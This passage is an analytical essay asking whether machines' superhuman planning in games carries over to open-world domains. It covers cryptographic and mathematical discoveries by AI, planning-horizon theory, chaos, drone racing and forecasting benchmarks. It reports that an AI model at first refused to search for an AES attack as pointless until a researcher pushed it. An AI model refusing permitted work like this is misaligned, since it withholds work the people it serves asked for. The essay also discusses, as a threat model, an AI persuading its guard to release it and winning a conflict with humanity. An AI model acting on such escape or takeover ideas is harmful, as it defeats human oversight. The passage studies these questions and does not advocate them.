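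This is a clearer case of misjudgement than move 37, because Krenn is an expert on this kind of design and he rejected a correct one after looking at it. The solution was unrecognisable because it borrowed an idea that physicists already knew from a neighbouring area of optics. As with the Russian work on quantum noise, the software used human knowledge in a way no human had thought of.

Krenn and colleagues say their method should work wherever there is an enormous number of possibilities, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. These are close to the conditions that make a closed game suitable for search. Simulator speed is a practical difficulty. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) reduced it in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* by training a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. The network quickly picks out promising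 designs, and the simulator then checks them.

### An attack on a signature scheme

AlphaTensor is the only one of these systems that searches the way AlphaZero does. The language models behind the most striking results of 2026 have even less in common with a game program than AlphaEvolve or Urania do. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, reason in words, and run calculations as needed. Nobody gives them a list of legal moves, and their work may be scored only at the end. Their successes are therefore evidence that there is more than one way for machines to find solutions humans had not found, but not that AlphaZero's way works everywhere.

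Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes are used to prove that a message came from a particular sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

The security of HAWK rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an efficient method for finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find such a method. Several copies of the model read the literature, tested ideas with calculations and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found how to make it work. An Anthropic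 researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, gave occasional advice, mostly about organising the work. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are also much weaker than their designers had thought, though breaking them remains impractical. Restoring HAWK's security would require keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal.

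The attack was relatively easy to check because a computer can run it from beginning to end. If the program recovers the secret key, the attack works, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026, a month before publishing it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July.

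### A proof checked by computer

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a machine can verify each one. Writing formal proofs used to take experts a great deal of time. By September 2026, a group of AI agents could formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code.

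Proving a theorem in formal mathematics resembles playing a closed game, since the proof assistant Lean fixes the legal steps and checks whether a proof is complete. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that combined language models with AlphaZero's training and search to prove formal statements. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture differently, writing a proof in ordinary mathematical language as well as a version in Lean.

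Under the conjecture, waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at their peak (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). Christopher Sogge proposed it in 1991, and mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The model proved it in every dimension, which also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The key to the proof is a newly constructed differential equation. The model found the proof on 18 October, and it was formalized in Lean the next day.

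Mathematicians had written down the result 35 years earlier but had not found a way to derive it. Lean could check what followed from the new equation, so they did not need to judge whether it looked promising.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. If it leaves out a condition, Lean may correctly verify a proof of something else. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, raise this point about an earlier OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. But a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than a proof, so people have much less to check.

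People had to read the whole argument to check any result that lacked a formal proof. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case and are often easier to check than a general proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced nothing worth publishing for around nine in ten. Checking each attempt let OpenAI keep the successes and discard the rest.

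### Finding, checking and understanding

The argument from games is that people will neither foresee a stronger planner's plans nor readily evaluate them. The results outside games strongly support the claim about foresight. Cryptographers had not found the symmetry in HAWK, and Adhikari's colleagues had not thought of the extra loop, despite years of looking for such things. But in these cases, once people had the solution, they could evaluate it with a test that didn't depend on whether it looked right.

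The test matters most when an expert's first impression is wrong. Krenn would have rejected a correct design if he had relied on judgement alone. Because the design could be checked by calculation, its unfamiliarity hardly mattered.

A reviewer can approve a solution without understanding it if the test covers everything that matters, which is much easier in algebra than in engineering. Running the HAWK attack shows that it recovers a key, which is all anyone needs to know about it. But a high score for a detector does not show that engineers could keep hundreds of mirrors steady, or that heat will not obscure the signal.

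Confirming a result also does not explain it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen writes that the paper presenting another OpenAI proof, in quantum information theory, buries its central idea among routine details, and that the accompanying Lean proof gives him no understanding. OpenAI seems to accept that confirming a result differs from understanding it. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts a form of raw research data and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

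Mathematicians had encountered something similar before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof tens of thousands of pages long. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood the proof when the startup Axiom Math formalised it with AI in November 2026. Formalising it revealed 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

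Checking a solution can also take longer than finding it. Anthropic's model discovered a second attack, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This version scrambles a message in seven rounds instead of the standard ten. The attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its type, but it still requires about 2^105 encrypted messages, far too many for anyone to run it and see whether it works. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

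The model had at first refused to look for the attack, reporting that AES was too well studied to have anything left to find. A very low prior keeps a game program from trying a move in much the same way. A researcher had to tell the model repeatedly to aim for something difficult and new. The researcher did not know what the attack would be, and knew too little cryptography to check it quickly, but was right that the search was worth continuing. Anthropic now spends most of its time in this work verifying the model's results, and expects academic cryptographers to have the same problem soon.

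## What changes when the model of the world is imperfect?

Mathematical proofs and detector designs share much of what makes a closed game easy to search, because a computer can check or simulate every attempt. Most open-world planning has fewer of these advantages. A closed game provides five things, and losing any of them can affect the planner, the people who try to foresee and evaluate its plans, or both.

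| A closed game supplies | Without it, the planner | Without it, people | Effect on the argument from games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | mispredicts some results | also mispredict some results | Weaker, unless the planner's model is much better than ours |
| A full list of actions | has to think of options itself | can't go through every option | Stronger about foresight |
| A clear goal | has no reliable score to learn from | may disagree about whether a plan is good | Weaker about finding plans, stronger about evaluating them |
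| Free repetition | gets far less practice | are hardly affected | Weaker |
| Quick results | is slow to learn which judgements were right | wait longer to see if a plan worked | Weaker about finding plans, stronger about evaluating them |

The lack of a list of possible actions supports the argument most. Without one, a planner may miss its best option, just as the endgame tablebase left out castling in Pogosyants's puzzle. But people can't list the options either, so more remain to be found, and nobody can block them all in advance. This only favours a planner that can generate its own options, which AlphaZero cannot do.

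The most serious loss is probably the ability to repeat a situation at will. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, but a government can't hold the same negotiation twice. A planner can learn from records of what people have done, as language models do, but those records contain little about the results of strategies that people rarely or never try, which are the ones that matter here.

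Vague goals and slow results make solutions harder for anyone to judge. The experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months working out how to score its solutions. Someone reviewing a ten-year plan has no early result to check and must go by whether the plan looks right. That is how commentators first judged move 37 and how Krenn judged the optics experiment.

How much the loss of exact rules matters depends on how often the planner's model is wrong and on what happens after an error.

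### How errors add up

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and the planner predicts the result of each step correctly with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, the plan works with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the probability per step is 0.999, the plan's chance of working rises to about 95%.

| Chance of predicting each step correctly | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
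|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Neither assumption is very realistic. Errors often share a cause, since a planner that misjudges someone's character may mispredict that person repeatedly. Its errors then come in clusters, which makes both a perfect run and a disastrous one more likely than the table suggests. Many errors also do no harm, as when a driver expects a green light, gets a red one, and still reaches the airport.

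The calculation also assumes that the planner commits to all 50 steps at the start. Suppose instead that it checks the result of each step and replans from there, and that after a wrong prediction it only has to try the same step again. With 99% accuracy, it then needs about 50.5 attempts on average and always finishes. If one error in ten can't be repaired, it finishes about 95% of the time, which is about as often as a planner that never replans but makes a tenth as many errors.

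Many programs that control machines work this way. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead, then observes what really happened and plans again after every step. *HaM-World* tested different planning lengths without changing the model. On each of the four test tasks, the best length was between 6 and 14 steps. When the planner looked 20 steps ahead instead of its usual 6, it did 9% to 86% worse on three of the tasks, and planning took three to five times as long.

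Replanning helps only if the planner receives the result in time and can still change course. It also makes review harder, because a person who has to approve a plan in advance can't read later steps that the planner hasn't chosen yet.

### Why a shorter horizon can be better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains mathematically why looking less far ahead can lead to better decisions. Its planner moves between a fixed number of states, collects a reward at each step, and has to estimate from experience where each action leads. The planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 the planner in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, and with γ at 0.9 about 10.

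The task sets the true discount factor, g, which determines how well the planner has done. But the planner may use a lower γ when it makes its decisions. If its model were exact, this could only save computing time. If the model comes from limited data, the planner's loss compared with perfect decisions is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(g − γ)·R / ((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2SAK/δ) / 2n)

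Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the planner has tried each action in each state. A decision rule assigns an action to every state, and K is the number of decision rules that could turn out to be the best.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when γ equals g. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks as the planner gets more data but grows as the planner looks further ahead, partly because K, the number of rules that could be best, grows. When γ is 0, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so only one rule can be best unless there are ties. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible rules, and at least 256 of them could be best when γ is close to 1.

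The number of candidates matters because the planner picks whichever looks best in its model. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking of ten plans will then seem about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a thousand about 3.2 points better. A larger search finds more good plans, but also more of the model's mistakes. Urania's useless detector designs, which were sensitive only at the test frequencies, were mistakes of this kind.

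Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, but planners did best on average with a much lower one. The best value rose with more data. The same pattern appeared in tree search on a larger problem, where the program had exact rules but could run only a limited number of simulations. A medium depth always gave the best results, and the best depth increased as simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) find in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may help especially when the planner can see only part of the situation.

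The argument from games requires an "accurate enough" model, and these results mean that a model can be accurate enough for a one-week plan but not for a ten-year one. They also mean that extra computing power can't fully make up for missing data. But a planner can find out how far ahead it can usefully plan by setting aside part of its data and using it to test different horizons. When Jiang and colleagues had planners do this, the planners did nearly as well as those using the best fixed horizon for each amount of data.

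### When a deeper search makes worse decisions

Even with exact rules, searching deeper can make the results worse if the evaluations of the final positions are unreliable. Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied this effect, called search pathology, in the early 1980s. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Pathology*, Beal built a simple mathematical model of game search and was surprised to find that the search's result was slightly less reliable than the evaluations it was based on. Nau independently found the effect in a large class of games.

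In Beal's model, every position is either won or lost, the two kinds are scattered at random, and the evaluation has a fixed chance of mistaking one for the other. Suppose that chance is 10% and each position offers two moves. The player to move is winning in about 62% of positions, the proportion that stays the same at every depth. The program looks ahead a certain number of moves, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works backwards to classify the current position as won or lost.

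| Moves looked ahead | Wrong verdicts on the current position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

A position is lost only if every move loses, so one mistaken evaluation is enough to make a lost position look won. A deeper search relies on more evaluations, any of which could be mistaken.

Chess and Go engines nevertheless play better when they search longer. Beal's model treats neighbouring positions as unrelated, but a single move in chess or Go usually changes a player's prospects only a little. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) describes a version of Beal's model in which positions have values on a continuous scale and each move changes the value by a limited amount. The pathology disappears in that version.

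According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the effect is worse when there are many legal moves, when nearby positions have little similarity, and when the evaluation can take only a few different values. Go has many legal moves, but nearby positions tend to be similar and the value network's estimates are finely graded. Nau and colleagues found the effect in some parts of chess and some versions of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits. The 2022 paper constructs abstract games, inspired by features of chess, in which the effect also occurs in Monte Carlo tree search.

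KataGo may have shown a mild case of this in the endgame problem where it found a winning move after a short search but a losing one after a longer search. In that problem, half a point separates a win from a loss.

Open-world problems, too, differ in how abruptly a small change can alter the outcome. A slightly larger budget usually has a slightly larger effect, but a password with one wrong character is as useless as a random guess. When outcomes change abruptly and the planner's evaluations are unreliable, planning further ahead may not help.

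### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor over each fixed period, even if the planner knows the laws of the system perfectly. If errors double every day, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting point extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. In the earlier example, by contrast, a planner that makes a tenth as many errors per step can carry out a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

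*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a bumper. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that limits on prediction apply even to a mind with unlimited computing power, because quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurements. They conclude that no amount of intelligence can raise the ceiling on some abilities. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks.

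A limit on prediction does not always limit what a planner can achieve. One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that Heninger's calculation involves no player, so it can't show how well anyone could play or where the limit for humans lies. A real player sees the ball before each flip and can replace an inaccurate forecast with a new measurement. Heninger also says that players often improve by avoiding the chaos and working on the more predictable parts of the game. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another commenter expects a capable planner to do the same, choosing plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

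How much an imperfect model limits a planner depends on the domain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) notes that people are partly chaotic, although some of what they do is predictable long in advance. A planner may be unable to predict what an official will say in a meeting next spring, but can be fairly sure that the official will want to keep the job. Chaos rules out a detailed plan that has to run for years without correction, but it is a much weaker objection to a plan that somebody adjusts along the way, or one that works however the unpredictable events turn out.

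### Learning to fly in a simulator

Drone racing lacks the exact rules of a game but still has a clear goal and quick results. Pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h, watching through an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, an autonomous drone system that races using only the drone's own sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

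Swift flies the drone with a small neural network and doesn't search during flight. The network turns an estimate of the drone's position and speed, and the location of the next gate, into commands. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, over 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that programs for board games can train in an "exact replica" of the conditions they will face. Their own simulator was not exact, because air flow is hard to calculate and fast flight blurs the camera image, so they corrected it.

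1. They flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds, while external cameras recorded exactly where it was.
2. They compared its real movements with the simulator's predictions. The differences were mostly consistent, so the simulator could look up similar moments from the real flights and add the same correction.
3. They compared the drone's own estimates of its position with the recordings. These errors were largely random, so the simulator learned to produce random errors of the same kind.
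4. They trained the network for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

Repeating the whole process brought almost no further improvement, but the corrections themselves were essential. In tests within the simulator, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other systems, one of which followed a precomputed fastest path around the track. That system had the best lap time when the simulated physics was simple and the drone knew exactly where it was. When either the physics or the sensor errors became realistic, none of the three could finish a lap, including the one that had been fastest.

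Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. Its 15 wins in 25 races put it at the champions' level but not clearly above it, since a system no better than they were would do at least this well about a fifth of the time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

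Swift also made tighter turns than the human pilots, most noticeably in a manoeuvre where the drone passes through one gate and then dives back through another below it. The pilots were faster at the beginning and end of this manoeuvre but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people plan only as far as the next gate, while training taught Swift to lose a little time early to save more later. This is a modest example of a machine finding a better option than people do, and timing the flights is enough to confirm it. Some of Swift's speed came from faster reactions rather than planning, since it reacted in 40 milliseconds while expert pilots take about 220.

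Fifty seconds of data could correct the drone simulator because physicists already knew most of the equations for drone flight, but there is no comparable simulator to start from for negotiation.

### From the laboratory to competitions

In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology entered a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers supplied the drones and the track. The organisers allowed one camera and no external tracking, so the team could not measure errors the way Kaufmann and colleagues had. Instead, the team trained its networks in many deliberately inaccurate simulators, randomly varying physical properties such as motor strength and air resistance, often by 40% or 50% (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). A network that can fly in all of these simulated worlds has a good chance of flying in the real one, even if nobody knows its exact properties. The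 drone completed its fastest lap even though the forces on it sometimes differed by more than 30% from those in the standard simulation.

The Delft drone beat three former world champions in successive knockout races. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls this the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international competition. The drone's best time for two laps was about 16.6 seconds, while the organisers recorded no human time under 19 seconds in the knockout races. But they recorded no finishing times for the three champions in their races against the drone, or for either drone in the final.

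The team had to trade speed for reliability. The safest network finished 88% of its 43 flights but took about 23 seconds to fly two laps. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it left out the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone, which could not detect other drones, flew into one of them.

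In the next contest, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone built by TII Racing by five races to four. The drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

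Kim used an advantage that Kaufmann and colleagues had noticed in 2023. Human pilots take more or less risk depending on the state of the race, while Swift ignored its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, even when well ahead. People can also often keep flying after a crash, which Swift had never been trained to do.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can confuse the drone's camera and that air disturbed by another drone can make it lose control. The team includes such disturbances in training, but she says they sometimes discover a problem only after a real race.

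## How far do the two sides carry the lesson into the open world?

The dispute over the argument from games is mostly about domains such as politics, business and the human mind, which lack the long-established physical equations that drone racers can rely on. One side expects a stronger planner's advantage to grow in these domains, because people understand so little of what is possible there. The other side expects it to shrink, because these domains are hard for anyone to predict and people may already do about as well in them as a planner can.

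### The case for a wider gap

In his 2016 essay, Yudkowsky treats Go as a small example of a larger effect. He expects "even more magic" in a complicated domain whose rules people only partly know. He means solutions that are better than any we can imagine and that work in ways we would not foresee even if we were told exactly what the AI was going to do.

His example is the brain of someone guarding an AI that has no outside access. Brains are very complicated and we understand them poorly, so a much more capable mind might find something to say to the guard that works for reasons nobody could have predicted.

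The example relies on both the brain's complexity and our ignorance of it. Complexity gives the AI more things to try, but our ignorance helps it only if it knows more about people than we do. Otherwise it would have more things to say but no better idea of which would work.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess mainly to argue that we can expect to lose a conflict with a far more intelligent AI without knowing how it would win. In the same way, someone playing Stockfish can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, also writes that developers of general AI are in the same situation as the makers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, who knew only that their programs would try to win.

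Chess programs show that we can expect a stronger player to win without being able to predict its moves. The unpredictability carries over to the open world more easily than the confidence about who will win. We expect Stockfish to win because it has a long record of winning from equal positions. General AI has no such record against people, and it might start with far fewer resources than they have.

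### An argument from human expertise

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) supports the same side with research on human experts. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The human brain's size depends on constraints such as the width of the birth canal and the energy the body can spare. It would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at the level those constraints allow.

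According to this research, experts recognise familiar patterns and, when a situation is new, simulate in their heads what might happen. A firefighter might imagine attaching a rescue harness in different places and notice that one of them would injure the person. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these simulations usually involve only about three causal factors and six steps. One professor used three factors to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after socialism, but he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive plants. A program could include that factor and thousands of others in its simulation.

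Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's group. The most accurate participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the topics, yet they predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most people were therefore well short of the limit on forecasting accuracy. The tournament doesn't show how much more accurate than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

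The same research also gives a reason for doubt, because people need feedback to develop expertise. Chess masters and weather forecasters become very good at their work, but intelligence analysts often don't, because their cases differ and they may never learn whether they were right. An AI doing the same analysis would lack that feedback too.

Sotala replies that an AI could learn from records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and checking it, and an AI could do the same with the vast number of conversations people have posted online. But such records contain little about strategies that nobody has tried.

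Sotala compares an AI to an expert game player, who adapts to the position better than a novice does but can't work out a winning strategy before the first move. He likewise does not expect the AI to draw up one plan that covers every possibility.

### Superhuman but not omnipotent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew the opposite lesson from AlphaZero in 2023. Sanders gives the fullest version in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay adapted from their work. ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which handles one kind of task, and AGI is artificial general intelligence. Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before it lost one. Yet he thinks it wins by doing what people do, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, only more effectively and consistently.

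Sanders expects general AI to be similar. If someone asked it for a fusion power plant, it would probably start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and work out which experiments to do next. Its inventions might well look familiar, because the laws of physics would limit them as they limit ours.

The gravitational-wave detectors are a useful test of this idea. Urania's designs obeyed well-known laws, and one used an old idea, so Sanders was right that the ingredients were familiar. But physicists needed months to understand that design, and a reviewer who had to decide in a day would not have understood it.

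He also argues that superhuman skill can't make up for a bad enough start. He puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo and a pawn at about 200 points, so without its queen it would play at roughly 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then be expected to score 99.7%. He calculated this rather than testing it in games, and the calculation assumes that each further loss of material lowers the rating by about the same amount. Shin's match against KataGo showed that the value of a head start also depends on the time limits and on how the program treats its opponent. But the general point matters for any conflict with AI, because people would start with nearly all the factories, money and legal authority.

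Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Sanders's essay that a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage in a domain that is more complicated and less well understood. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program. At the other extreme, 21st-century Russia could easily conquer the 11th-century world, although both sides would have the same kind of brain. He places chess much closer to the tic-tac-toe end. Another commenter suggested that AlphaZero may have found no shortcuts because chess has none. The physical world is different, in this commenter's view, because living cells are full of working molecular machines, which proves that it allows things our factories can't do.

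A third commenter doubted both parts of Yudkowsky's reply. The commenter argued that Russia would win because of its tanks and the economy behind them, and that it is much less obvious that 200 people with only modern knowledge could win. The commenter also thought greater intelligence might stop helping sooner in a complicated domain.

Sotala offers some evidence on when greater ability stops helping. A long-running American study followed people who had scored in the top 1% on ability tests when they were young. In the highest quarter of this group, 32% earned a doctorate and 7.5% a patent, compared with 20% and 3.8% in the lowest quarter. Greater ability still seems to help near the top of the human range, though the highest scorers may also have had better opportunities. The study can't show what happens far beyond that range.

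Another reply to Sanders compares chess with Go. Go engines changed the openings people play and revived moves that experts had considered bad, so perhaps machines find more new strategies in richer games. But three closed games, counting tic-tac-toe, are a weak basis for predicting the open world. Diplomacy offers far more options per turn than Go, yet DORA's unfamiliar strategies did badly against players with human habits. More options helped only when the program could also predict the other players.

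### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They say machines far outperform people at chess because people are slow, and that speed matters in few real-world tasks. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the overall system.

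Narayanan and Kapoor also attribute human power to knowledge and tools. Modern people can change the planet's climate, although their brains and bodies differ little from those of their distant ancestors. AI is another such tool, so they think the useful comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

Speed only partly explains why programs play chess so well, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. But AlphaZero also relied on speed to play the millions of practice games from which it learned to judge positions. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that few domains are like chess, but for a different reason, which is that few domains allow that much practice.

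*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, gives two cases where speed was not the obstacle. One is mathematics, where AI has proved results that people had worked on for years. The other is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. The mathematics is the stronger case, because AlphaFold could count as another example of people with a better tool. The earlier protein predictions also came from people using computer programs.

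The reply objects that this way of counting treats any improvement in AI as an improvement in people. It compares this with Kasparov's long-held view that a human and a computer together would play better chess than a computer alone. By about 2013, the human partner no longer added anything.

The argument from games depends on whether people can use AI to check plans that they could not judge alone. They can when a calculation can confirm the answer, as it could for the HAWK attack. Otherwise they have to trust the AI's opinion, which gives little protection if the same AI produced the plan.

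Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events such as elections. They think chance limits performance in such areas and that people are already close to the limit.

The prediction about persuasion conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's example of the guard. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised other persuasion tests for such low stakes, including one where the most a person could lose was a £20 bonus. The reply also mentions cases in which people came to serious harm after long conversations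 with chatbots. These cases show that such harm can happen, but not whether a skilled human manipulator would have had less influence.

### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting provides much better evidence, since people and AI systems can answer the same questions and events eventually settle them. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of its best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals in six tournaments. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

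| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The first five intervals come from *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last follows from the summer result and significance level that Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Still, four of the ten professionals finished above all 274 bots, even though we would expect a few of so many bots to do well by luck.

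The bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Winning a large contest usually takes some luck, but de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the bots' success.

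The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on a separate test. The institute had projected that AI would catch up in mid-2027, so parity came roughly a year early.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that language models and human forecasters are equal. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has not found language models as good as its forecasters in client work, though it says the sample is small. It also says Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in either 2026 tournament. Its objection that the questions are short-term is stronger. The spring questions, for example, would all be settled by May. A tie on those questions tells us little about forecasts for the next ten years.

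### What a tie can show about a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts a tie, since they expect AI to match trained people without meaningfully passing them. But we would also see a tie if AI were improving steadily and happened to be level with people in 2026. The results so far are consistent with both explanations. The bots gained about 19 points between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then only one point by the summer. That might be the start of a plateau, but the margin of error on the last change is about seven points either way, so rapid improvement could also have continued.

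The rise counts against one reason for expecting a ceiling. A year earlier, the bots' 20-point deficit might have suggested that forecasting needs something language models lack. Few people can now hold that view about short-term questions. But learning to match people is different from learning to beat them, especially if the bots rely on human judgement. Good Judgment suspects that some AI forecasts follow market prices, which combine many traders' opinions. A forecaster that mostly copies those prices could match the market without surpassing it.

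Some AI forecasters may already be better than the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another who said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a program can also profit by reacting to news faster than other traders, without predicting events further ahead.

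*Stižu superprognostičari* (Jutarnji list, 2026), reprinted from *The Economist*, says the key question is whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. Because of chaos, some limit must exist, but it may be well above what either has reached. One sign of this would be a mixed team of people and AI that reliably beat either alone, because its members could then correct errors that were not due to chance. Clear wins for AI over several tournaments would also be evidence against a limit at the human level.

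People and AI can also make the same mistakes, so a tie between them does not mean that both are close to the limit. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander cites this as a forecast that was too cautious, and says both groups have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

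### From forecasts to plans

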